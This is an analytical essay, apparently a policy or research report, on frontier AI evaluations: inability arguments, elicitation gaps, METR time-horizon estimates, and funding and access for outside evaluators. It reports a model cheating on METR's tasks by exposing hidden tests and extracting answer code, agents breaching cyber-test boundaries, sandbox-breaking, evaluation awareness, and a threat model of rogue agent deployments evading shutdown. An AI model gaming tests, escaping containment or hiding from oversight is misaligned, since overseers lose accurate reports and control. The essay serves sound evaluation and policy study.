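| Hacking: OpenAI's Critical | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Crossed | Safeguards and restricted access |
| Hacking: Anthropic's Tier 2 (fully autonomous operations) | Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Not reached | Inability |
| AI research: OpenAI's High | GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Not reached | Inability |
| AI research: Anthropic's test of replacing all its researchers | Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Not reached | Inability |
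| AI research: Anthropic's doubling of the pace of progress | The company as a whole, November 2026 | Met, by expectation | Anthropic was still working out the implications |

### Biology and hacking

The leading developers stopped arguing in 2025 that their models were unable to help with known biological weapons. That August, xAI (2025) reported in the model card for Grok 4 that the model's biology capabilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines". Making a weapon takes more than outscoring experts on a test, but such scores leave a developer little basis for claiming that the model can't help. xAI did not test nuclear or radiological capabilities, citing the strength of existing nonproliferation regimes. That argument depends on barriers outside the model, so elicitation can do little to confirm or refute it.

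Anthropic now separates known weapons (its CB-1 threshold) from novel ones (CB-2). In September 2026, it placed Opus 5.5 at CB-1 but not CB-2. In November, it concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either, partly based on an exercise in which teams of experts used the model on difficult but harmless biology projects. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results from the system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within the 16-hour limit without it. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

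Low feasibility scores are reasonable evidence against CB-2, though not an upper bound on capability. The card adds that the teams had significant operational problems, which sometimes came from the product and its tools and not necessarily from the model. A government laboratory with months to work could fix such problems. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision on CB-2 but wanted to know what score would have changed it. Unless a developer states that score in advance, outsiders can't tell how close a model came to the threshold, or whether a modest elicitation gap would have changed the decision.

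OpenAI gradually gave up the inability argument for hacking. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cyber capability. A month later, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described GPT-5.4 Thinking as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level. By July, OpenAI was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both hacking and biology, including Luna, the cheapest, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, its top cyber level. It announced that Astra had reached that level on 1 September, about seven months after it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

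Anthropic has handled the same problem by releasing one model in two forms. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) explains that Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If the two forms share one model, the case for Fable's safety can't depend on what the model is unable to do. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that for version 5.2, classifiers block requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. An older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. This arrangement may still rely in small part on an inability argument, because the older model is a safer substitute only if it is less capable or has adequate safeguards of its own.

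Anthropic still claims that Mythos 5.2 falls short of its Tier 2, which describes a model able to run cyber operations completely autonomously, invent new attacks and adapt to stay inside a system. The available tests are becoming too easy to show how far short it falls. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. Mowshowitz considers another test, ExploitBench, essentially saturated. When a model gets nearly all the proxy tasks right, the developer has to argue that the real task is much harder than the proxies, and elicitation research can't supply that argument.

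Misalignment is hard to place in the table because developers now combine several arguments about it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, supports its conclusion about misaligned models with eight claims. One is that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", an inability claim much like the stealth half of Google DeepMind's scheming case. Others concern whether the models are misaligned at all and whether monitoring would limit the harm. The first limitation the report lists is that covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos 5.2 turned out to have more of them, but Anthropic judged them still too weak to invalidate its argument. The model's progress also weakened two claims about undetected misalignment, but Anthropic said its conclusions had been overdetermined. Google DeepMind could not have said the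 same in 2025, when its case depended almost entirely on inability.

### AI research

Until November 2026, automated AI research looked like the domain where inability arguments would last longest. None of the GPT-5.6 models reached OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement. Anthropic also reported no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress that it could attribute to AI.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold in Anthropic's policy. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to this. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings what would take two years without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the increase, and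 Anthropic must think that continuing the trend would bring still greater acceleration.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, which had a small sample and coarse questions. It also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

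Anthropic revised the threshold in its August report and said leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR then saw the private version and, according to Zinner, calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

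In its review, part of a wider 11-week assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports these figures and adds that METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On the 1.9 estimate, AI alone would then account for a pace of about 1.7 times the baseline. The policy requires only that automation explain a substantial part of the doubling, so the total pace matters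 more than this figure.

The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, put the pace at 1.88 times the baseline, with a confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28. Of 100 alternative fits, 32 reached 2 or more. Anthropic concluded that the model had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. Mowshowitz objected that such figures cannot rule out a factor of two. The next day, in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones.

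The two documents are consistent, because the policy applies when Anthropic "observes or expects" a doubling. But the finding is a forecast, not a judgment that a threshold was "crossed" or "not ruled out" in the sense used for biology, and outsiders can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In comments reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details would help others speed up.

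A test for dangerous biology skills measures how good one model is, so an elicitation gap directly lowers the result. Measuring the pace of progress involves comparing models, so the error cancels out if evaluators miss the same amount of ability in each one. If they miss more in each new model, they underestimate the pace. The AI Security Institute's finding that newer models make better use of large budgets suggests that this could happen when evaluators keep their budgets fixed. Evaluators could also overestimate the pace by preparing newer models more carefully than old ones.

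### What METR's measurements can support

To estimate a model's 50% time horizon, METR gives it more than a hundred software tasks, which take skilled people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, and records how often it succeeds. It then fits a curve relating success to task length. One simple way to write such a curve is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*),

where *p*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance is one half, so *H* is the time horizon. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, a horizon of four hours does not mean that the model works for four hours, and the figure applies only to the kinds of task in the test.

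In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, and got three very different results. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted source code containing details of the expected answer.

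| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The estimates are so far apart because a few long tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50% for a strong model. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of these tasks. Counting them as failures assumes, without evidence, that the model could not have solved the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do, although finding a hidden test suite takes some skill, which is relevant if the concern is hacking. METR considered none of the figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other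 leading models and could not fully automate AI research.

This is a kind of elicitation problem that the earlier experiments did not cover. Sol solved a different problem from the one evaluators had set, rather than hiding an ability or failing for lack of a good prompt. METR thinks that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so better elicitation might bring out more honest attempts. But building tasks that leave no opening for cheating would help just as much.

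The difficulty continued after Sol. METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

METR has had more success with a narrower inability claim. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but lacked the means to make it highly robust. The agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent. METR therefore judged that they could not hide a large deployment from an active investigation, or keep one running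 against a determined effort to shut it down.

An evaluator could defend that claim in early 2026, though no longer the claim that "these agents can't act without permission." But METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

### How long an inability argument lasts

The payoff window is the period during which better elicitation can still change a safety decision. A rough estimate needs three numbers: the measured horizon *H*, the horizon *H\** at which the developer would need a different safety argument, and the doubling time *d*. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it is

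*H* × 2^(*m*/*d*).

Setting this equal to *H\** and solving for *m* gives the window:

*m* = *d* × log₂(*H\**/*H*).

Suppose the measured horizon is 4 hours, the threshold is 32 hours and the doubling time is 4 months. The horizon has to double three times to reach the threshold, so the window is 12 months. If the evaluators measured only half of the model's true horizon, that horizon is already 8 hours, so only two doublings remain and the window is 8 months.

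If an evaluation underestimates a model's ability by a factor of *g*, the window shortens by *d* × log₂ *g*, wherever the threshold is. A twofold error always shortens it by one doubling time. This may not matter much early on, but at a measured horizon of 16 hours the whole window is 4 months, and the same error means that the model has already crossed the threshold. Elicitation is therefore most likely to change a decision shortly before the crossing, when the least time remains to improve elicitation.

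The choice of how to score cheating moves Sol's estimated threshold crossing by about 18 months, more than four times as much as a twofold elicitation gap. With the same illustrative threshold and doubling time, an estimate of 11.3 hours leaves about 6 months before the crossing. At 71 hours the model is already past the threshold, and at 270 hours it would have crossed about a year earlier.

The research itself also takes up part of the window. Open Philanthropy's 2025 grants were to last between six months and two years. If the window is actually eight months, a six-month study leaves two months to use the result, and a two-year study finishes 16 months after the threshold is crossed. After the crossing, the research is still useful only if its methods work on later models.

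Other simplifications make the formula less reliable than its neat answers suggest:

- The doubling time can change. *METR Time Horizons* (the post's full title adds "Now 10x/Year") described growth that corresponds to a doubling about every 3.6 months. Its best guess was a slowdown in 2026–27, though it allowed for faster growth if AI sped up research. If the doubling time in the example fell from 4 months to 2 after the first doubling, the window would be 8 months instead of 12.
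- A 50% success rate may be the wrong standard for danger. With *k* = 1, a model with a 4-hour horizon would still complete a 32-hour task about 11% of the time. Under the 10% pass mark that Anthropic used in 2023, that model would already count as able to do the task.
- Someone may release better agent software that raises the horizon overnight. The formula spreads progress evenly, so it misses such jumps.
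- Developers don't define their biology and hacking thresholds in hours. An expert's time on a software task says little about whether a model could help design a virus.

Developers may also be late to notice that a model has crossed a capability threshold, which leaves them less time to act. Anthropic warned in its first prospectus that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after the fact. A week later, Zinner notes, the company added that this had already occurred.

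### A closing window or a moving one

One reading of this record is that elicitation science has little time left to be useful. Leading developers no longer rely on inability arguments for known biological weapons or ordinary hacking, and Anthropic has met one of its two tests for AI research. As the earlier worked example showed, a negative result is also less reassuring when the previous model came close to the threshold. Evaluation awareness weakens that reassurance further, and Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Someone starting a doctorate on elicitation in 2026 could reasonably doubt that any frontier developer will still be making inability arguments by the time they finish.

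On the other reading, developers replace each inability claim they give up with a narrower one about a higher threshold. Anthropic stopped claiming its models couldn't help with known weapons and now claims they can't help create novel ones. METR's rogue-deployment claim follows the same pattern. Elicitation matters at least as much for each new claim as for the last, because the model is closer to doing serious harm.

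The record since 2025 fits the second reading better, but the new windows look harder to work within than the old ones. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in hacking in about seven months, roughly the length of the shortest grants Open Philanthropy offered. Testing is also harder at the higher thresholds. Evaluators could check basic virology with multiple-choice questions, while CB-2 required two working days from teams of specialists, and graders able to judge original research. Few other groups could repeat that exercise, so there would be little data on how often it misses a capability.

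Thresholds can also move for reasons other than evidence. In the formula, doubling *H\** from 32 to 64 hours lengthens the window by one doubling time, as much as a twofold elicitation error shortens it. Anthropic's August report revised the thresholds for both AI research and novel weapons. A revision may well improve a badly drawn threshold, and METR's objection to the February case, that research could speed up well before full automation, was a good reason to reconsider the AI research threshold. But if a company revises a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company did so because the old threshold was in the wrong place or because it had become inconvenient.

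Inability arguments will also last longer for models behind the frontier. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't rely on safeguards that users can remove, so inability may be its only argument for release. Open-weight models reach each threshold later than the leading closed models, so evaluators can reuse elicitation methods that were developed too late to use on frontier models. This gives older elicitation research a second chance to be useful, if the developers of open models run the tests.

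Elicitation skills remain useful after a developer switches from inability arguments to safeguards. Anthropic's plans for the AI research threshold include making its internal teams better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined. Joshua Clymer proposed the same comparison between testers and attackers for capability tests. A researcher who knows how to measure whether testers have tried hard enough could work on either capability tests or safeguards.

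### Whether a failed argument changes decisions

All of this assumes that a developer will behave differently when its inability argument fails. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the password-locked models, doubted this in early 2025. If companies built AI within four years that outperformed the best human experts at virtually all cognitive work, he put the chance that they would show a very low risk of catastrophe at under 20%. He did not expect any company that failed to show this to stop on its own, because a long pause would ruin its competitive position. He also thought that a more responsible company might be right to continue, because its models could help reduce the danger from other companies' models.

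Greenblatt concluded that some tests could support a safety case if the result were good, but would change nobody's actions if it were bad. He valued research more if it could produce evidence of danger that other people would understand, or help developers choose between safety techniques. Elicitation can do both. A demonstration that a model can break into a server matters even without a company safety policy.

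Anthropic's policy revision of February 2026 supports part of his prediction. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the new version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reproduces that criticism and the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who listed costly choices the company had made for safety, including aggressive filtering of biology requests and a delay to Mythos.

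The revision also changed what a failed test triggers. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, explains that the new policy puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. An overall assessment can include evidence that a threshold ignores. But it also lets a developer compensate for a failed inability argument by giving more weight to its other arguments, so better elicitation is less likely to decide the outcome.

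Companies changed some decisions when an inability argument failed. Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards when they could no longer rule out that their models could help with biological weapons. By 2026, Anthropic was giving most users a restricted version of its best model. These measures have commercial costs, since classifiers also block legitimate work. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor, which suggests that many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

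In those cases, the developer could still release the model. Cases in which a failed inability argument alone made a company stop are much harder to find. After Anthropic announced in November that it had met the AI research threshold, it said it would evaluate the implications and publish further reports. Its policy includes plans for closer monitoring and more ambitious security work, but the company says of the more demanding measures it recommends to the whole industry, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow its own progress unless others do too.

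Twenty days after that announcement, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. This is the best evidence against the view that companies never slow down alone. Amodei called the delay substantial in an industry where leading American developers are often only a few months apart. But Mathur (2026) reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that he presented it as a proactive step to meet a higher safety standard and said no incident had prompted it. The explanation Mathur reports does not tie the delay to a particular test result.

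Elicitation has therefore had its clearest effect where the developer had a practical alternative to arguing that its model lacked a capability. A test can be useful within weeks if the company responds by adding a classifier. But if a bad result would require the company to stop for a year, the test's effect depends on the company's willingness to do so. More accurate scores will not create that willingness, which no developer has yet shown.

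## New money and new obstacles for evaluators, 2026

In 2024, Apollo Research called for more investment in evaluations. By the end of 2026, donors and investors had committed far more money to evaluators, and Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let some evaluators work inside the companies. It is therefore hard to call evaluation as a whole neglected now. Whether elicitation science is still neglected is less clear, because most of the new money is for other purposes and money can't buy some of the things evaluators lack.

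### What donors and investors paid for

In August 2026, METR announced that it had received funding commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. CNBC (2026) compared this with the $13.6 million in contributions that METR reported to the IRS for all of 2024.

The two figures measure different things, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. In October 2024, the Audacious Project committed about $38 million to METR and RAND, a research organisation, for joint work (RAND, 2024). METR's share was roughly $17 million, more than everything it reported receiving that year. If donors pay the new $71 million over three years, METR will get about $24 million a year, less than twice its 2024 contributions. The $71 million is still a lot for this field, at two and a half times the $28 million in the 2024 count of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants.

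On its *Updates* page, METR says the money is for studying autonomous capabilities, tracking whether AI is speeding up its own development, evaluating monitoring systems, assessing risks, investigating incidents "and more". Elicitation research would fit under the first, but METR doesn't name it. In a job advert, METR said it planned to run more evaluations, faster and more reliably. It was also working on a second version of its time-horizon test because models were close to exhausting the first. Both plans require spending on building and running tests.

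Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, announced a $40 million funding round in the same month and grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during the year. It builds benchmarks that measure how well models perform tasks in particular industries. A business choosing between two models wants to know how well each will do the work it needs done, and has little reason to pay for an estimate of the best score a determined expert could get from either.

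The large philanthropic funders also expanded their giving. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) was on course to more than double its AI safety grants in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million to reducing AI risk in 2025 and apparently about $177 million in the first half of 2026. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, planned to give up to $100 million, more than triple its 2025 total, some of it for causes other than AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, planned to give away $1 billion across all its causes. These sums partly overlap, because funders sometimes give through one another, and none includes a separate figure for elicitation.

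Interpretability has attracted commercial interest on a much larger scale. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the interpretability company Goodfire for over $5 billion, about 70 times METR's new commitments, and that Goodfire had declined. A purchase price reflects what a buyer hopes to earn, not what will be spent on research, but this one suggests that interpretability researchers can raise money from people who expect a profit. Nobody has an equally obvious commercial reason to fund a study of how far safety tests understate a model's abilities.

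### Inviting evaluators in

In 2026, AI agents being tested reached real computer systems outside their test environments several times. In September, Dario Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, with access similar to employees', and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month, executives of six large technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

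States also began to build a legal framework. California's governor signed one law on independent verification organisations and another that creates a state register of AI auditors. Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes the idea of verification organisations, wants governments to license them to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Connecticut and Virginia have taken similar steps, and two members of Congress introduced a federal bill with a comparable provision in July. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported around the time of the accord that no law yet required outside evaluations.

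Anthropic took on Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, in September. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the wider arrangement that followed in October, in which only METR has the highest of three tiers of access. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may publish |
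|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Its own findings, with narrow redactions |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Safeguards, and whether models behave as intended | Terms still open in September |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Two reports, with confidential details redacted |
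| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI's usual practice is to redact confidential details |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | Its findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

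Most of this work concerns how models tend to behave and whether safeguards would catch them. SecureBio's review comes closest to checking an inability argument, since Anthropic still claims its models can't help create novel biological weapons. OpenAI said its first assessments would focus on alignment and safeguards. This fits the change in developers' safety arguments, because a company that relies on safeguards has more reason to have them tested. But it also means only part of the sudden demand for evaluators is for capability elicitation.

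### Access and time

An evaluator looking for an upper bound on a model's capabilities needs a version that doesn't refuse, good agent software, permission to fine-tune and enough time. Before release, only the developer can provide these.

Access has improved in some ways since ARC Evals tested GPT-4. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a "railfree" version of the model, its unedited written reasoning, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own agent software. The guide should help with one common cause of low scores, since METR didn't have to work out from scratch how to run the model well. A month earlier, OpenAI had published advice for outside testers, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which noted that many earlier evaluations had treated models like chatbots.

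METR did not list permission to fine-tune among the things it received. That permission was also missing in 2023, and the experiments on hidden abilities have since made it look like the most serious omission.

Evaluators are also short of time. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release and narrowed its assessment to fit, but got only four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, says outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Four days is enough to run a test that is already built, but hardly enough for the repeated rounds of elicitation that Goemans and colleagues recommended when the threat is a sophisticated attacker.

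More staff would help a little, because several people can try different methods at once. But some steps have to be done in order, and companies set the evaluators' deadline when they choose a release date. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal requirements would change this.

Embedding evaluators in AI companies could ease both problems. Six METR staff at Anthropic have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of the company's risk assessment teams. If those teams can fine-tune models, METR may now be able to as well, and it can start more than a few days before a release. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, but evaluators could probably do most elicitation without them.

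OpenAI's agreements are narrower. Apollo has a team of six for four months, and Transluce has six weeks, with a longer follow-up planned for early 2027. METR would choose its own priorities and run "elicitation experiments", but the first phase covers only one training run. OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but objected that they have no access to the company's Slack messages and can talk to only some of the staff, which is far from what Altman had promised.

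### Who pays and who can publish

The usual worry about paid auditors applies here. Koivula and Tlaie's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while it audited the company's accounts and overlooked signs of fraud.

Elicitation makes this kind of pressure unusually hard to detect. If an evaluator tries new prompts for one week and then stops, readers see a low score and can't tell that a second week would have raised it. An evaluator who wants to keep a client can therefore produce a welcome result by stopping early, without falsifying anything.

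Anthropic pays for Faculty's work directly and has a separate business relationship with Accenture, which promotes Anthropic's products to companies. METR has more financial independence. On its website, METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. Its supporters include foundations, individual donors and the AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. However, it uses large amounts of free computation from the companies it evaluates. METR has disclosed that this, together with its work on unreleased models, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". The new donations could pay for METR's use of public models, but they don't give it the right to test unreleased ones.

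Koivula and Tlaie proposed that companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. They estimated that a large company would contribute $10 million to $50 million, so two contributions of $50 million would exceed METR's commitments. Anthropic also says money for evaluators should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Such a fund would stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, which is a major part of the problem. Companies would still decide what to show the evaluators unless the law or the fund's rules required access.

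Control over publication caused a dispute in October. Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed editorial independence in September, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said the companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. That was a change from June, when its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

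Anthropic's agreement with METR is the clearest answer so far. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories, and that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compared the scheme to bank supervision, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. That comparison is somewhat too favorable, because Anthropic, unlike a bank, can choose who examines it.

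OpenAI's agreement with Apollo also rules out redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable. But OpenAI can remove evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, and Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on its investigation of one of the year's incidents. The company said they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators.

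Balesni added that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this account. It said it was finalising contracts with evaluators and remained committed to embedding them.

The two explanations may overlap, since an employee who gives an evaluator information the company considers confidential has both communicated with an outsider and possibly broken a rule. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. Fair or not, the dismissals could still affect other employees. Evaluators rely on staff to mention unfinished experiments and awkward results that nobody put in a report, and staff who are unsure of the rules will probably say less.

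After OpenAI announced its agreements in November, all three researchers argued that the terms made it easy for the company to hide what it wanted to. They saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI described the agreements as a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a statement in which the company also said they supported its commitments under the White House accord.

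### A shortage of people

Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said in 2026 that the organization was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the new money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. A few months earlier, METR had told donors that strong interest from candidates was helping it recruit. Both statements can be true if demand for METR's work grew faster than its staff. METR had 31 people in McAleese's 2025 count and still had fewer than 50 full-time employees in October 2026.

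The six people at Anthropic equal about a quarter of the 25 technical staff listed on METR's website. That leaves fewer people for METR's other work, including the OpenAI assessment, the next version of its time-horizon test and any research on elicitation. Its technical staff include Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the password-locked models, and Jean-Stanislas Denain, who co-wrote the survey of post-training enhancements. They are among the people best placed to study how much capability a test misses, but companies, governments and journalists now constantly ask METR for assessments.

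Qualified people without conflicts of interest are also hard to find. Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their career. METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff and has disclosed that some of its people have close personal relationships with them. Strict rules against such ties would improve independence but make the shortage worse.

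Funders can reduce the shortage over several years by paying to train people or to attract experts from psychology, security and other fields. Raising salaries works faster, but if METR hires a researcher from another safety nonprofit, the field has no more researchers than before.

### When the test is the danger

Evaluators get closer to a model's best performance by removing its safeguards and giving it better tools. In a hacking test, these changes also make the model more dangerous to the outside world.

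In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of cyber evaluations. It blamed test configurations, weak controls and more capable models. It also said that some cyber tests deliberately lower safeguards to measure underlying capability. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations that summer and later resumed them. During a halt like this, outsiders can't check a company's claims about what its model is unable to do.

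METR (2026) said at the end of August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its own evaluations. In March, however, someone had stolen a key from METR that gave access to public models, and attackers later probed its public systems. METR believed they had reached no sensitive information. Still, the incidents show why a developer might hesitate to give a small nonprofit a version of its model that never refuses, let alone the weights.

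More money would help here by paying for better isolation, security staff and monitoring. But realistic tests often need a connection outside the test environment. If a model can detect that it is isolated, it may also recognize that it is being tested and underperform as a result. Evaluators may therefore have to accept less realism and a wider margin of error to keep tests safe.

### How much reaches elicitation science

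Some of the new money clearly isn't for elicitation science. Vals AI's funding round pays for industry benchmarks, Anthropic pays Faculty to test safeguards and behaviour, and Goodfire works on interpretability. The philanthropic totals and METR's $71 million could include a substantial amount for elicitation, but nobody has published a breakdown.

METR's recent updates suggest that it spends much of its time checking particular claims. Between March and early November 2026, its list of updates included four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, two stress tests of companies' monitoring systems and two pre-release evaluations of new models. No title on the list mentions elicitation, though a careful review of a company's risk report should cover how hard the company tried to bring out its model's abilities. The list also leaves out much of METR's research, including the Frontier Risk Report.

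This kind of work sometimes raises the same question as elicitation science. One claim Apollo will assess at OpenAI is that strong evaluations don't bring out attempts to subvert the company's safeguards. Whether that is reassuring depends on how strong the evaluations were, and Apollo could learn something general about this. But its task for the four months is to reach a verdict on OpenAI's models rather than to measure how often methods like its own miss a problem.

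If METR does little elicitation science, lack of money now seems unlikely to be the reason. A twentieth of its new commitments would be about $3.6 million, near the top of the range that Open Philanthropy offered for single projects in 2025. Experienced researchers' time is scarcer than money. A donor who wants more elicitation science would probably achieve more by paying researchers to work only on that than by adding to an evaluator's general budget, because urgent audit requests would otherwise take up the researchers' time.
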